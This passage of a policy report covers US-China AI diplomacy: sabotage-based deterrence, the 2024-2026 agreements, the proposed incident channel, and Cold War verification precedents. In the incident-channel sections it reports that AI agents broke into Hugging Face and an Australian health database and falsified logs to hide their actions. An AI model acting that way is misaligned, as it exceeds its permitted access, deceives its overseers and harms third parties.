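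In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis argues that sabotage would probably only delay an AI project, because developers monitor training closely and can go back to the last good version of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In simulations Abecassis had seen, American and Chinese players sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. To deter a determined rival, a state would probably have to threaten targets beyond AI, with a much higher risk of war.

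Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even if it only slows a rival. It makes the most dangerous methods less attractive, and a rival that wants to protect itself must spend money on defences. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but an agreement is supposed to provide dependable restraint, which is much more than a delay.

RAND researchers assessed the proposal more harshly in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), and Mazarr restated their objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. If leaders did believe the threat, he adds, each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, and a misreading could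 start a war.

### Seeing the rival's progress

Deterrence by sabotage works only if each state can tell when the other is getting close to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that they can.

- Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it had needed far less computing power than they expected.
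- A breakthrough might come faster than intelligence agencies can detect and interpret it.
- Many developers work at many sites, so there is a lot to watch.
- The spying needed to follow a rival's progress can also be used to steal its secrets, which gives the rival a reason to block it.

A state could therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the American government sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistakes this for a rush to build superintelligence.

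Abecassis points out that the plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang is circular. They want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but a state may need inspections to know when to make the threat. An intelligence recursion is also a poor trigger for sabotage, because companies automate their research gradually and may never take one step large enough to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work with vague red lines. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying where the threshold is, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is loose, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while outsiders might not notice that a company had automated its research. Their better answer is that states will be tempted to attack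 a threatening project whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, so poor visibility is a danger of the race itself.

Critics and defenders disagree mainly about facts. Abecassis notes that some people think a recursion could move too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage at all, since the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

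### Whether sabotage also needs cooperation

A state can prepare sabotage without its rival's consent, but it cannot make the threat stable alone. Each side would have to tolerate a good deal of spying and leave its data centres open to attack. Each would also have to understand which projects the other considers intolerable and believe that it would be safe if it avoided them, since a state that expects an attack anyway has no reason to hold back.

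Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They say that a minimal version needs no new treaties, but that more stable versions include verification and enforcement. They see the threat as a way to reach an agreement, since rivals would be unlikely to accept a halt unless they could detect and stop violations.

The Cold War standoff also depended on cooperation. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles and promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to watch the other. Tolerating spies inside AI companies would be harder than tolerating satellites. The United States and China are already quarrelling over distillation, which needs only ordinary access to a model, so they are unlikely to ignore spies who could copy the model itself.

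Even if states reached this balance, it might not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers became good at resisting cyberattacks and covert sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly says that stability depends on each side having enough visibility and ability to sabotage the other.

Mazarr proposes almost the opposite of what MAIM requires. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would disperse, conceal and harden its own. Mazarr thinks there is too little trust for the promises to be enough on their own, and so relies more on these protections, which are meant to make an attack pointless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience.

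The choice between these plans depends largely on how superintelligence arrives. If it came suddenly and gave its owner decisive power, a well-protected project would frighten every rival, and protecting it further could provoke an attack. If it came unevenly over many years, as Mazarr expects, no single advance would be worth a war, and protection would calm both sides. Nobody knows which will happen, but both plans need the rivals to cooperate in some way.

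### Replies to the view

One reply is that shared danger can make restraint self-interested. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) cites the atomic bomb. Only the United States had it for the first four years, but the arms race that followed brought Americans closer to destruction than ever before. John F. Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would end in war at between one in three and even. Within a year, Washington and Moscow, still bitter rivals, had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. This also supports the crisis argument, although in this case a near miss was enough to bring about agreement.

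A shared danger helps only if both leaders believe in it. Trump called the warnings "a hoax" in September, according to The Straits Times. Chinese experts seem to be taking the problem more seriously. The Hindustan Times reported that Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, has said models should not keep improving themselves without human involvement. If Washington rates the danger lower than Beijing does, China has little reason to expect American restraint.

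A second reply is that a lead can make talks easier, because the leader can slow down a little without falling behind. Similarly, in Roussel and colleagues' model, a strong leader preferred a pause at a lower level of danger than the laggard did. But the laggard also has to agree. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it offered to put atomic energy under international control and give up its weapons once the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the offer and built its own bombs.

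China has long resisted negotiating with the United States in fields where it thinks it is behind. An adviser to the Chinese government told the Hindustan Times that Beijing may no longer need to link AI talks to chip supplies, because Chinese companies have released so many impressive models since April. A narrower American lead might therefore make China more willing to talk, but also make the United States more afraid of slowing down.

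The most convincing reply is that limited agreements require little trust. When the two governments announced the incident channel in September, they also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If one side fails to report an incident, the other is usually no worse off than it was without a channel. By contrast, a state that observes a pause while its rival secretly breaks it could lose its lead, or much more.

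Supporters of the fourth view can accept all this and still argue, correctly, that a reporting channel restrains nobody. They also have a strong case against an unverified pause, because neither side could check that the other was keeping its promise. That case weakens as each side gets better at monitoring the other.

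## What the United States and China have agreed on AI since 2024

The United States and China have made a handful of agreements about AI since 2024, none of which limits what either country may build. The agreements consist of matching sentences in the two governments' separate statements or, in the weakest cases, one official's account of what the leaders told each other, so it matters who recorded them.

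### Geneva, May 2024

At their November 2023 meeting in California, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI. The only session was in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side, with support from the ministries and agencies for science, planning, industry and the internet. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing saw them as another way to support the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. This difference probably explains some of the confusion over the agenda that Ryan Hass complained about.

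The two sides issued no joint text. Each published its own short account, and their complaints were largely unrelated. The United States objected to Chinese misuse of AI, while China objected to American restrictions.

That August, Jake Sullivan and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed to arrange a second round of talks on AI, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reported. They also agreed on a video call between military commanders, which took place in September. The second round of AI talks never took place under Biden.

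The two governments found it easier to agree at the UN. In 2024 each co-sponsored the other's non-binding General Assembly resolution on AI, the American one on safe and trustworthy systems and the Chinese one on helping developing countries build capacity.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

At their last meeting as presidents, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to accounts published by both governments. The United States, Britain and France had made this commitment in 2022, so only China's agreement was new.

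The promise required little of either government, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. AI could also still interpret warning data, choose targets or recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide may do little more than approve the recommendation. Sun Chenghao, in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, and that the two sides need to find red lines both can accept. They had not done so when Biden left office two months after the promise.

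Even so, this is the firmest point of agreement between the two countries on AI, because each put it in writing in terms so similar that neither could later claim to have meant something else.

### The gap

Official talks then stopped. In July 2025 the Trump administration published a plan for winning the AI race, and three days later China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, likely to be based in Shanghai. A year later, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first on AI between the two countries under Trump.

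Those talks came 28 months after the Geneva session, a long time in AI development. OpenAI had announced GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, the day before Geneva. By the time officials met again, the company was explaining how its agents had broken into other people's computers.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The first news about AI came in spoken remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Guo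 spoke of promoting the development of AI and improving its governance for the benefit of the whole world. He did not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

Bessent also thought talks could start within four to eight weeks. China never confirmed this, as AI Safety in China noted at the time, and the talks took about four months to start.

In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and finds the same pattern. Liu concludes that Washington publicized deals afterward, while Beijing publicized a doctrine. Both called the relationship one of "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. Such vague language can get talks started, but it also lets each side accuse the other of breaking a promise it never made.

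### Washington, September 2026

Trade negotiators prepared the next step. On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York for economic talks, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that they also discussed AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent's main concern on AI that weekend was setting up a channel for incidents. Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks. With trade officials in charge, AI had the attention of people close to both leaders, but it also became one item in a bargain about tariffs and coal.

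Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. The Trump administration published its list of results, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the last evening, and China released its own list the next day. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts AI seventh of the eight.

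The lists match in substance. Both include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for incidents. According to Xinhua, the promised work on military crisis communications is to end in a memorandum.

The American and Chinese texts differ only slightly. The next exchange is due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the name, but the Chinese list still uses "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry, when asked about this, said it "respects the US side's wording", without adopting the term.

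The two leaders had a larger disagreement about AI than the texts show. Before the summit, Trump wrote that China shared his wish to leave AI as it was. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Both positions allow for a channel for reporting accidents, which is probably why the two countries could agree on one.

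### The incident channel

Each government's written account of the incident channel is one sentence long. Everything else known about it comes from officials' remarks and from experts describing what it would need.

The dialogue seems to have two purposes. The first is for the two countries to warn each other of dangers they both face. Before the summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks such as uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the news site Arab48. The second is to reassure each other, since each country's reaction to the other is also a danger. In November, Bessent said the wider dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Warnings have to be quick and technically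 precise, but reassurance is harder because the other side has to believe it.

Nobody has publicly defined an incident. Experts have suggested quite different definitions, most of them in interviews with VOA:

- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger to be an autonomous agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission.
- Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, for example an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
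- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would include both accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI.
- Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether a stolen model or a market crash would count.

Triolo's trigger could produce frequent calls, many of them about minor intrusions. Chan's would produce very few, and might miss an agent that broke into a system without damaging it. Sisson's definition includes strange behaviour that never leaves the laboratory. The other side would learn most about loss of control from reports of this behaviour, but governments are least likely to share them, because doing so would also reveal what their companies' best unreleased models can do.

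In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Such incidents were easy to define because very few events could qualify. AI incidents are harder to define because they range from nuisances to catastrophes, and may look alike in the first hour.

The governments have not announced who would answer a call either. Triolo thinks each side would need dedicated technical staff, in an existing AI safety institute or a new regulator. CAISI would be a natural choice in the United States. China has no equally obvious counterpart, because several agencies share responsibility for AI. Bessent's Treasury negotiated the channel, but a finance ministry would be an unusual contact for an urgent call about a runaway AI agent. Sisson adds that anything affecting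 nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

A phone line between the two governments is also of little use if either can refuse to answer in protest. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin.

Governments also can't report incidents they don't know about. Triolo points out that both countries would first need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents at home before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. Existing rules were written for other purposes. A California law in force since January 2026 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. China has required network operators since November 2025 to report serious cybersecurity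 incidents within hours, but those rules mainly concern incidents on the operator's own network and could miss an AI agent that leaves a company's network and causes trouble on someone else's.

The remaining problem is how to protect sensitive information. An engineer who explains how an agent escaped may also reveal how to attack the company that built it. Triolo believes the channel could stay useful in tense periods if the two sides solve this problem.

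### If the agents had entered a Chinese network

A call might concern accidents like OpenAI's in 2026. Nearly 700 agents broke into Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report relayed by VOA. The agent in the Australian health database got in as early as June, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article by ChinaTechNews staff. The public heard of it about three months later.

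Both victims had friendly relations with the United States, so they had little reason to suspect the American government of attacking them. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November that if agents reached sensitive infrastructure in the United States or China, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack, according to The Straits Times.

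If the same 700 agents had entered the network of a Chinese power company, Chinese defenders would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders working from American servers and covering their tracks. A covert operation by American intelligence would have looked much the same. The Chinese government would have had to decide whether to disconnect parts of the grid, and whether to retaliate, before it knew who was responsible.

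The American government might know less than the Chinese government did. Unless OpenAI had noticed the escape and reported it, American officials would first hear of the intrusion from China. An honest official would then have to say that the United States was looking into it, and a dishonest official would give the same answer.

Once OpenAI had identified the agents, Washington could do better by sending Beijing the addresses they were using and the exact minute the company would shut them down. If the intrusions stopped at that minute, China would know the Americans controlled the agents. It still wouldn't know the break-in was an accident, because a government running a deliberate attack can also stop it on schedule. The agents' original instructions would be better evidence, but OpenAI might not want to hand them over, and someone could have forged them.

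A history of honest calls would probably help most. A government that had reported several embarrassing accidents before the crisis would be easier to believe during it. This is a reason to set a fairly low threshold like Triolo's, at least at first, even if it means a lot of dull messages. It also supports the modest hope experts expressed to VOA before the November meeting that the two sides would begin by exchanging information about recent incidents.

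The reverse case is harder because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight. The agents inside an American power company might run on a Chinese model that a criminal had downloaded in a third country. Beijing could not switch them off. It could only deny operating them, and Washington would have no quick way to check. Either government could also use the channel to blame a deliberate attack on a runaway AI. A researcher at Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS) warns that rivals who already distrust each other could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation. A phone line reduces that risk, but how much depends on details the two governments have yet to settle.

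### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

It is unclear whether the dialogue met. Neither government appears to have announced a formal session in November, a list of delegates or an exchange of testing methods. Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In September, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had described the promised "next exchange" as a likely reference to that meeting. The two governments met the deadline if the leaders' conversation counts, but probably missed it if the dialogue requires talks between specialists.

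Public accounts of the conversation give little detail. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. Trump told reporters that safeguards, at least minimal ones, were positive. Asked what minimal safeguards would be, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported.

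Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump went further and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He said the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. He had insisted in September on leaving AI alone, so the announcement was still a change. At the same press conference he repeated that whoever wins the AI race wins. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, concluded, probably rightly, in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead.

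As of early December, neither government seems to have published any text on the guardrails or any operating rules for the incident channel. Their next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami later this month, where Trump and Xi are expected to hold their fourth meeting of the year.

### What Bessent said about military decisions

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he then gave a second version, in which both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

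The first promise covers any military decision, down to which target a drone strikes. The second covers only the launch of a major operation, so a general could order an offensive and leave every later decision to machines without breaking it. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" of 2024, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendations every few seconds is still involved.

The understanding is also less firmly established than the one on nuclear weapons. VOA reported that it appears in no written statement from the talks, and China's public account contains only Xi's general call to keep AI under human control. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, but if a Chinese commander later delegated a major operation to AI, Washington could not cite any commitment against it that Beijing had signed or even published. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who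 welcomed the understanding, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends.

On paper, the new understanding is more ambitious than the Lima statement because it covers most military activity, not just nuclear weapons, but it is a weaker commitment in every other respect.

### The meeting with Putin

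Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi on 19 November for the first meeting of the three countries' leaders on their own. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'Making history'* (2026), Trump and Putin came up with the idea themselves, without their policymakers, and the meeting lasted about an hour and a half.

This time there was a joint text, the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026). Its four points are reforming the UN, producing more refined petroleum, limiting the reach of the International Criminal Court, and avoiding nuclear war. The three countries also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. All three governments published nearly identical versions, which differ mainly in the order of the names (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*).

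None of the four points concerns AI, although Putin said afterwards that the leaders had discussed it. He described only a broad agreement among all three that they should pay attention to some uses of AI to prevent security threats, according to iDNES.cz, which cited The New York Times.

The omission is odd because the leaders could have added the 2024 American and Chinese commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, which would have extended it to Russia. They did repeat the line that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed in 1985, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Nobody has explained why they did not add the commitment, though perhaps nobody thought of it. Jennifer Hong of the Institute for Indo-Pacific Security told the Los Angeles Times that no staff had prepared Trump for a serious discussion of nuclear arms.

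The declaration is poor evidence of restraint in any case. The same three countries, with Britain and France, had issued the sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting that it might use nuclear weapons. Shenzhen does show that the three can agree on a common text quickly when they want one.

### The chip rules and the Qiushi essay

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. The new rules also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Trump acknowledged that the timing might "insult" Xi. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and Beijing reserved the right to retaliate.

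The meeting went ahead despite the US chip rules, and Trump and Bessent came home claiming more agreement on AI than before. In 2024 China had suspended nuclear arms control talks over US weapons sales to Taiwan, but in November 2026 it did not suspend the AI talks over the chip rules, at least not at once. One reason may be that China minds these controls less than it used to. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they could still buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own. The controls may still have made the dialogue less productive. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that seeking limited cooperation while cutting China off from the AI supply chain does not create the conditions for productive dialogue.

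Beijing also appears to take the danger more seriously. In November Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

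The Qiushi essay is some evidence that Chinese leaders are beginning to see an existential threat in AI, which Kyle Chan had argued they did not. The party journal's editors choose such essays carefully. But the essay is not official policy, and the party has its own reasons to call for more global governance, since China would like to help write the rules. In the pause-or-race example, Beijing's estimate of the expected loss may be rising, which would make a deal easier. Trump meanwhile told the leaders in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good".

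### How much the agreements ask of the two countries

The United States and China have made agreements about AI, and AI came up every time their leaders met in 2026. The agreements consist of political statements and one confidence-building measure that may not be working yet. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

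An agreement can depend on great powers to join it, let others verify what they do, accept penalties, and stay when relations worsen. The United States and China have shown that they will join an agreement as long as it doesn't limit what they do. They have accepted no verification. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods comes closest, but it would let each country learn only how the other tests its models, not see the results.

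The United States and China have also not agreed to any penalties for breaking their promises on AI. US chip export controls hurt China, but they do not serve as such a penalty, because no amount of caution by Chinese developers would get them lifted.

The evidence is mixed on whether this cooperation will last. The Geneva dialogue met only once and did not continue under the next US president. The 2026 dialogue started again almost from nothing, with a new name and different officials. It has since continued despite tighter chip controls, which is encouraging, but it depends heavily on two leaders who currently want to get along. The same negotiators now handle both AI and trade, and the trade truce is temporary. In September the two leaders extended it by only two months beyond 10 November.

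### Whether anyone else helped

Third parties played a small part in 2024. Switzerland hosted the Geneva talks, and Peru hosted the APEC summit where Biden and Xi met. Track-two dialogues probably helped prepare the statement on nuclear weapons, as Jack Shanahan believes.

There is no public sign of a mediator in 2026. Bessent and He negotiated directly, and the presidents took turns hosting. Putin came to Shenzhen as a participant with his own aims, and the meeting he joined produced less on AI than the one between Trump and Xi.

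Australia disclosed the break-in at its health portal on 23 September, the day Xi's visit began, and the United States and China announced the incident channel within three days. Bessent had already been pressing for a channel the weekend before, so the disclosure did not prompt the proposal.

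## Whether compliance can be checked without trust

The promises the United States and China have made about AI since 2024 include no way to check compliance. This matters much less for the incident channel than it would for a limit on training, because a rival could gain a lot by secretly breaking such a limit.

Good verification reduces how much the two sides need to trust each other. In the pause-or-race example with an expected loss of 2.5, a state should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival is also pausing is above 50%. Suppose its estimate starts at 40%, and then inspectors who would catch 60% of cheats visit the rival and find nothing. An honest rival always passes and a cheat passes 40% of the time, so the chance that the rival is honest rises to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4), or 62.5%, and the state should pause. With an expected loss of 2.1, the state would need to be 90% sure,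 and a clean inspection would raise its estimate from 40% to 90% only if the inspectors catch at least about 93% of cheats.

But inspection itself requires cooperation, because the inspected state has to let inspectors in, and what they see may help its rival. American and Soviet negotiators argued over this problem for decades.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the UN General Assembly set up a commission to find ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. The US State Department asked a group of advisers, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, for a proposal. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the advisers thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they wanted a UN authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among many countries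 so that no state would have a large advantage if the system collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the commission, presented a tougher version on 14 June. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) would have given the authority ownership or management of any atomic activity that could threaten world security. The authority would license and inspect the rest, with free access for its staff. Owning the dangerous plants would also simplify inspection, because any such plant run by someone else would be illegal and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

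Baruch wanted fixed penalties for anyone who held a bomb or the material for one, seized the authority's plants, obstructed its staff or ran a dangerous project without a licence. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. He wanted punishment to be fast because a state that seized a plant might build a bomb within a year.

The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its know-how only after the control system was working, while the Soviet Union would have to start by allowing a survey of its resources. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have learned Soviet secrets and then abandoned the process with little loss to itself.

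Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. He wanted every state to promise never to use atomic weapons, not to make or keep them, and to destroy all stocks within three months, according to a cable from the Australian delegation at the United Nations (1946). States would have six months to pass laws against violations, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. A committee would work out controls and sanctions, and the Security Council veto would stay. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that Gromyko said in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

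Moscow later softened on that point. In October a scientific adviser to its delegation, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, shows that on 9 November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies that would work within the Security Council system.

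By the end of 1946 the American and Soviet governments had both accepted inspection in some form, but they could not combine their plans. Each plan required the other side to give up its main protection first, which was the bomb for the Americans and secrecy for the Soviets. A compromise on timing would still have left the dispute over the veto. Inspectors under the Security Council could have reported a Soviet violation, but the Council could not have punished it without Soviet consent. If the veto were removed, a majority that usually sided with Washington could have punished the Soviet Union over its objections.

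The commission concluded in December that a ban alone could not protect the states that obeyed it, according to a document published by the Wilson Center (1946). On 30 December it adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

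This failure is weaker evidence about verification than it seems, because neither government much wanted the negotiations to succeed. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe believe that the Truman administration had lost hope by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda. They also think the veto was probably worthless, since the only real sanction against a great power was war.

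Any deal on AI would face the same problem of which step comes first. If it began with a count of chips, China might lose more than the United States, because American data centres are mostly in plain view, while perhaps a third of China's chips were smuggled in.

### The test ban and the eight-nation memorandum

Nuclear tests are easier to monitor than nuclear programmes, because the waves from an explosion travel through air, water and rock. In 1958 American, Soviet and other experts estimated that a network of 170 control posts would detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, according to the National Security Archive. Smaller underground tests could be mistaken for earthquakes, so inspectors might have to visit the site. The experts did not settle who would staff the posts or decide when a visit was necessary.

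The United States and Britain wanted international posts on Soviet soil and an agreed number of inspections each year. For nearly three years the Soviet delegation accepted the principle of international verification, according to an Anglo-American statement from April 1962 held by The American Presidency Project. But in November 1961 Moscow proposed that each country rely only on its own instruments.

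On 16 April 1962 eight states outside the two alliances offered a compromise at the disarmament conference in Geneva. They were Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). Their memorandum proposed replacing the international posts with national ones. It also proposed an international commission of a few highly qualified scientists, "possibly from non-aligned countries", as a delegate quoted it to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. The commission would receive data from the posts and assess suspicious events. If an event remained in doubt, the parties "could invite" the commission to visit.

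Both sides accepted the memorandum as a basis for talks and then argued about the word "could". The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twelfth Meeting* (1962) records the argument on 3 May. Semyon Tsarapkin, for the Soviet Union, said that inspectors could come only when the suspected state invited them. Arthur Dean, for the United States, said that inspection had to be obligatory in some circumstances and that no single member of the commission should be able to veto it. Britain's delegate later asked the Soviet delegation whether the state would be obliged to invite inspectors or free to choose, and proposed leaving the matter aside for the moment.

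Dean also pointed out that the memorandum did not say how large the commission would be, how it would vote, who would pay for it or whether its scientists would represent their governments. Ethiopia's delegate had already said that it was not a blueprint for a treaty. This vagueness helped both sides accept the memorandum, but it also let them avoid the hard question. In a telegram to the U.S. Department of State, the American delegation admitted that its approach worked only as long as the Soviets stayed rigid, and that it would be in a "difficult position" if Moscow produced a draft treaty based on the memorandum.

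By early 1963 the Soviet Union would allow three inspections a year and the United States wanted at least seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. The Americans said that the Soviets could hide underground tests of less than five kilotons, though most neutral delegates doubted that so many inspections were necessary. Washington's offer had also caused confusion. In April the State Department told its ambassador in Moscow to say, if asked, that the United States had never meant to suggest it would accept only two to four inspections, according to the department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*.

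The difference between three and seven visits was small relative to the trouble it caused. If the instruments left 50 doubtful tremors a year and one of them was a secret test, inspectors choosing at random would have a 6% chance of finding it with three visits and a 14% chance with seven. With either number, deterrence would have depended mostly on choosing the right site, which required instruments and intelligence. The Soviets saw each extra visit as another opportunity for Western spying.

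In November 1962 the General Assembly recommended that, if there was no full test ban by the new year, countries should ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It also recommended a temporary halt to underground tests, with an international scientific commission to identify tremors. The Soviet bloc voted against that paragraph of the resolution, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to the ban but left out the underground halt. The treaty needed no inspectors because each country could detect the forbidden tests from outside the others' territory.

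The three countries therefore banned only what they could verify. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but they went on testing underground for decades. The scientific commission was never set up, so nobody knows whether neutral experts could have handled a real dispute. The Soviet Union did eventually accept inspectors, when Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to them in the 1987 missile treaty.

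### The Biological Weapons Convention

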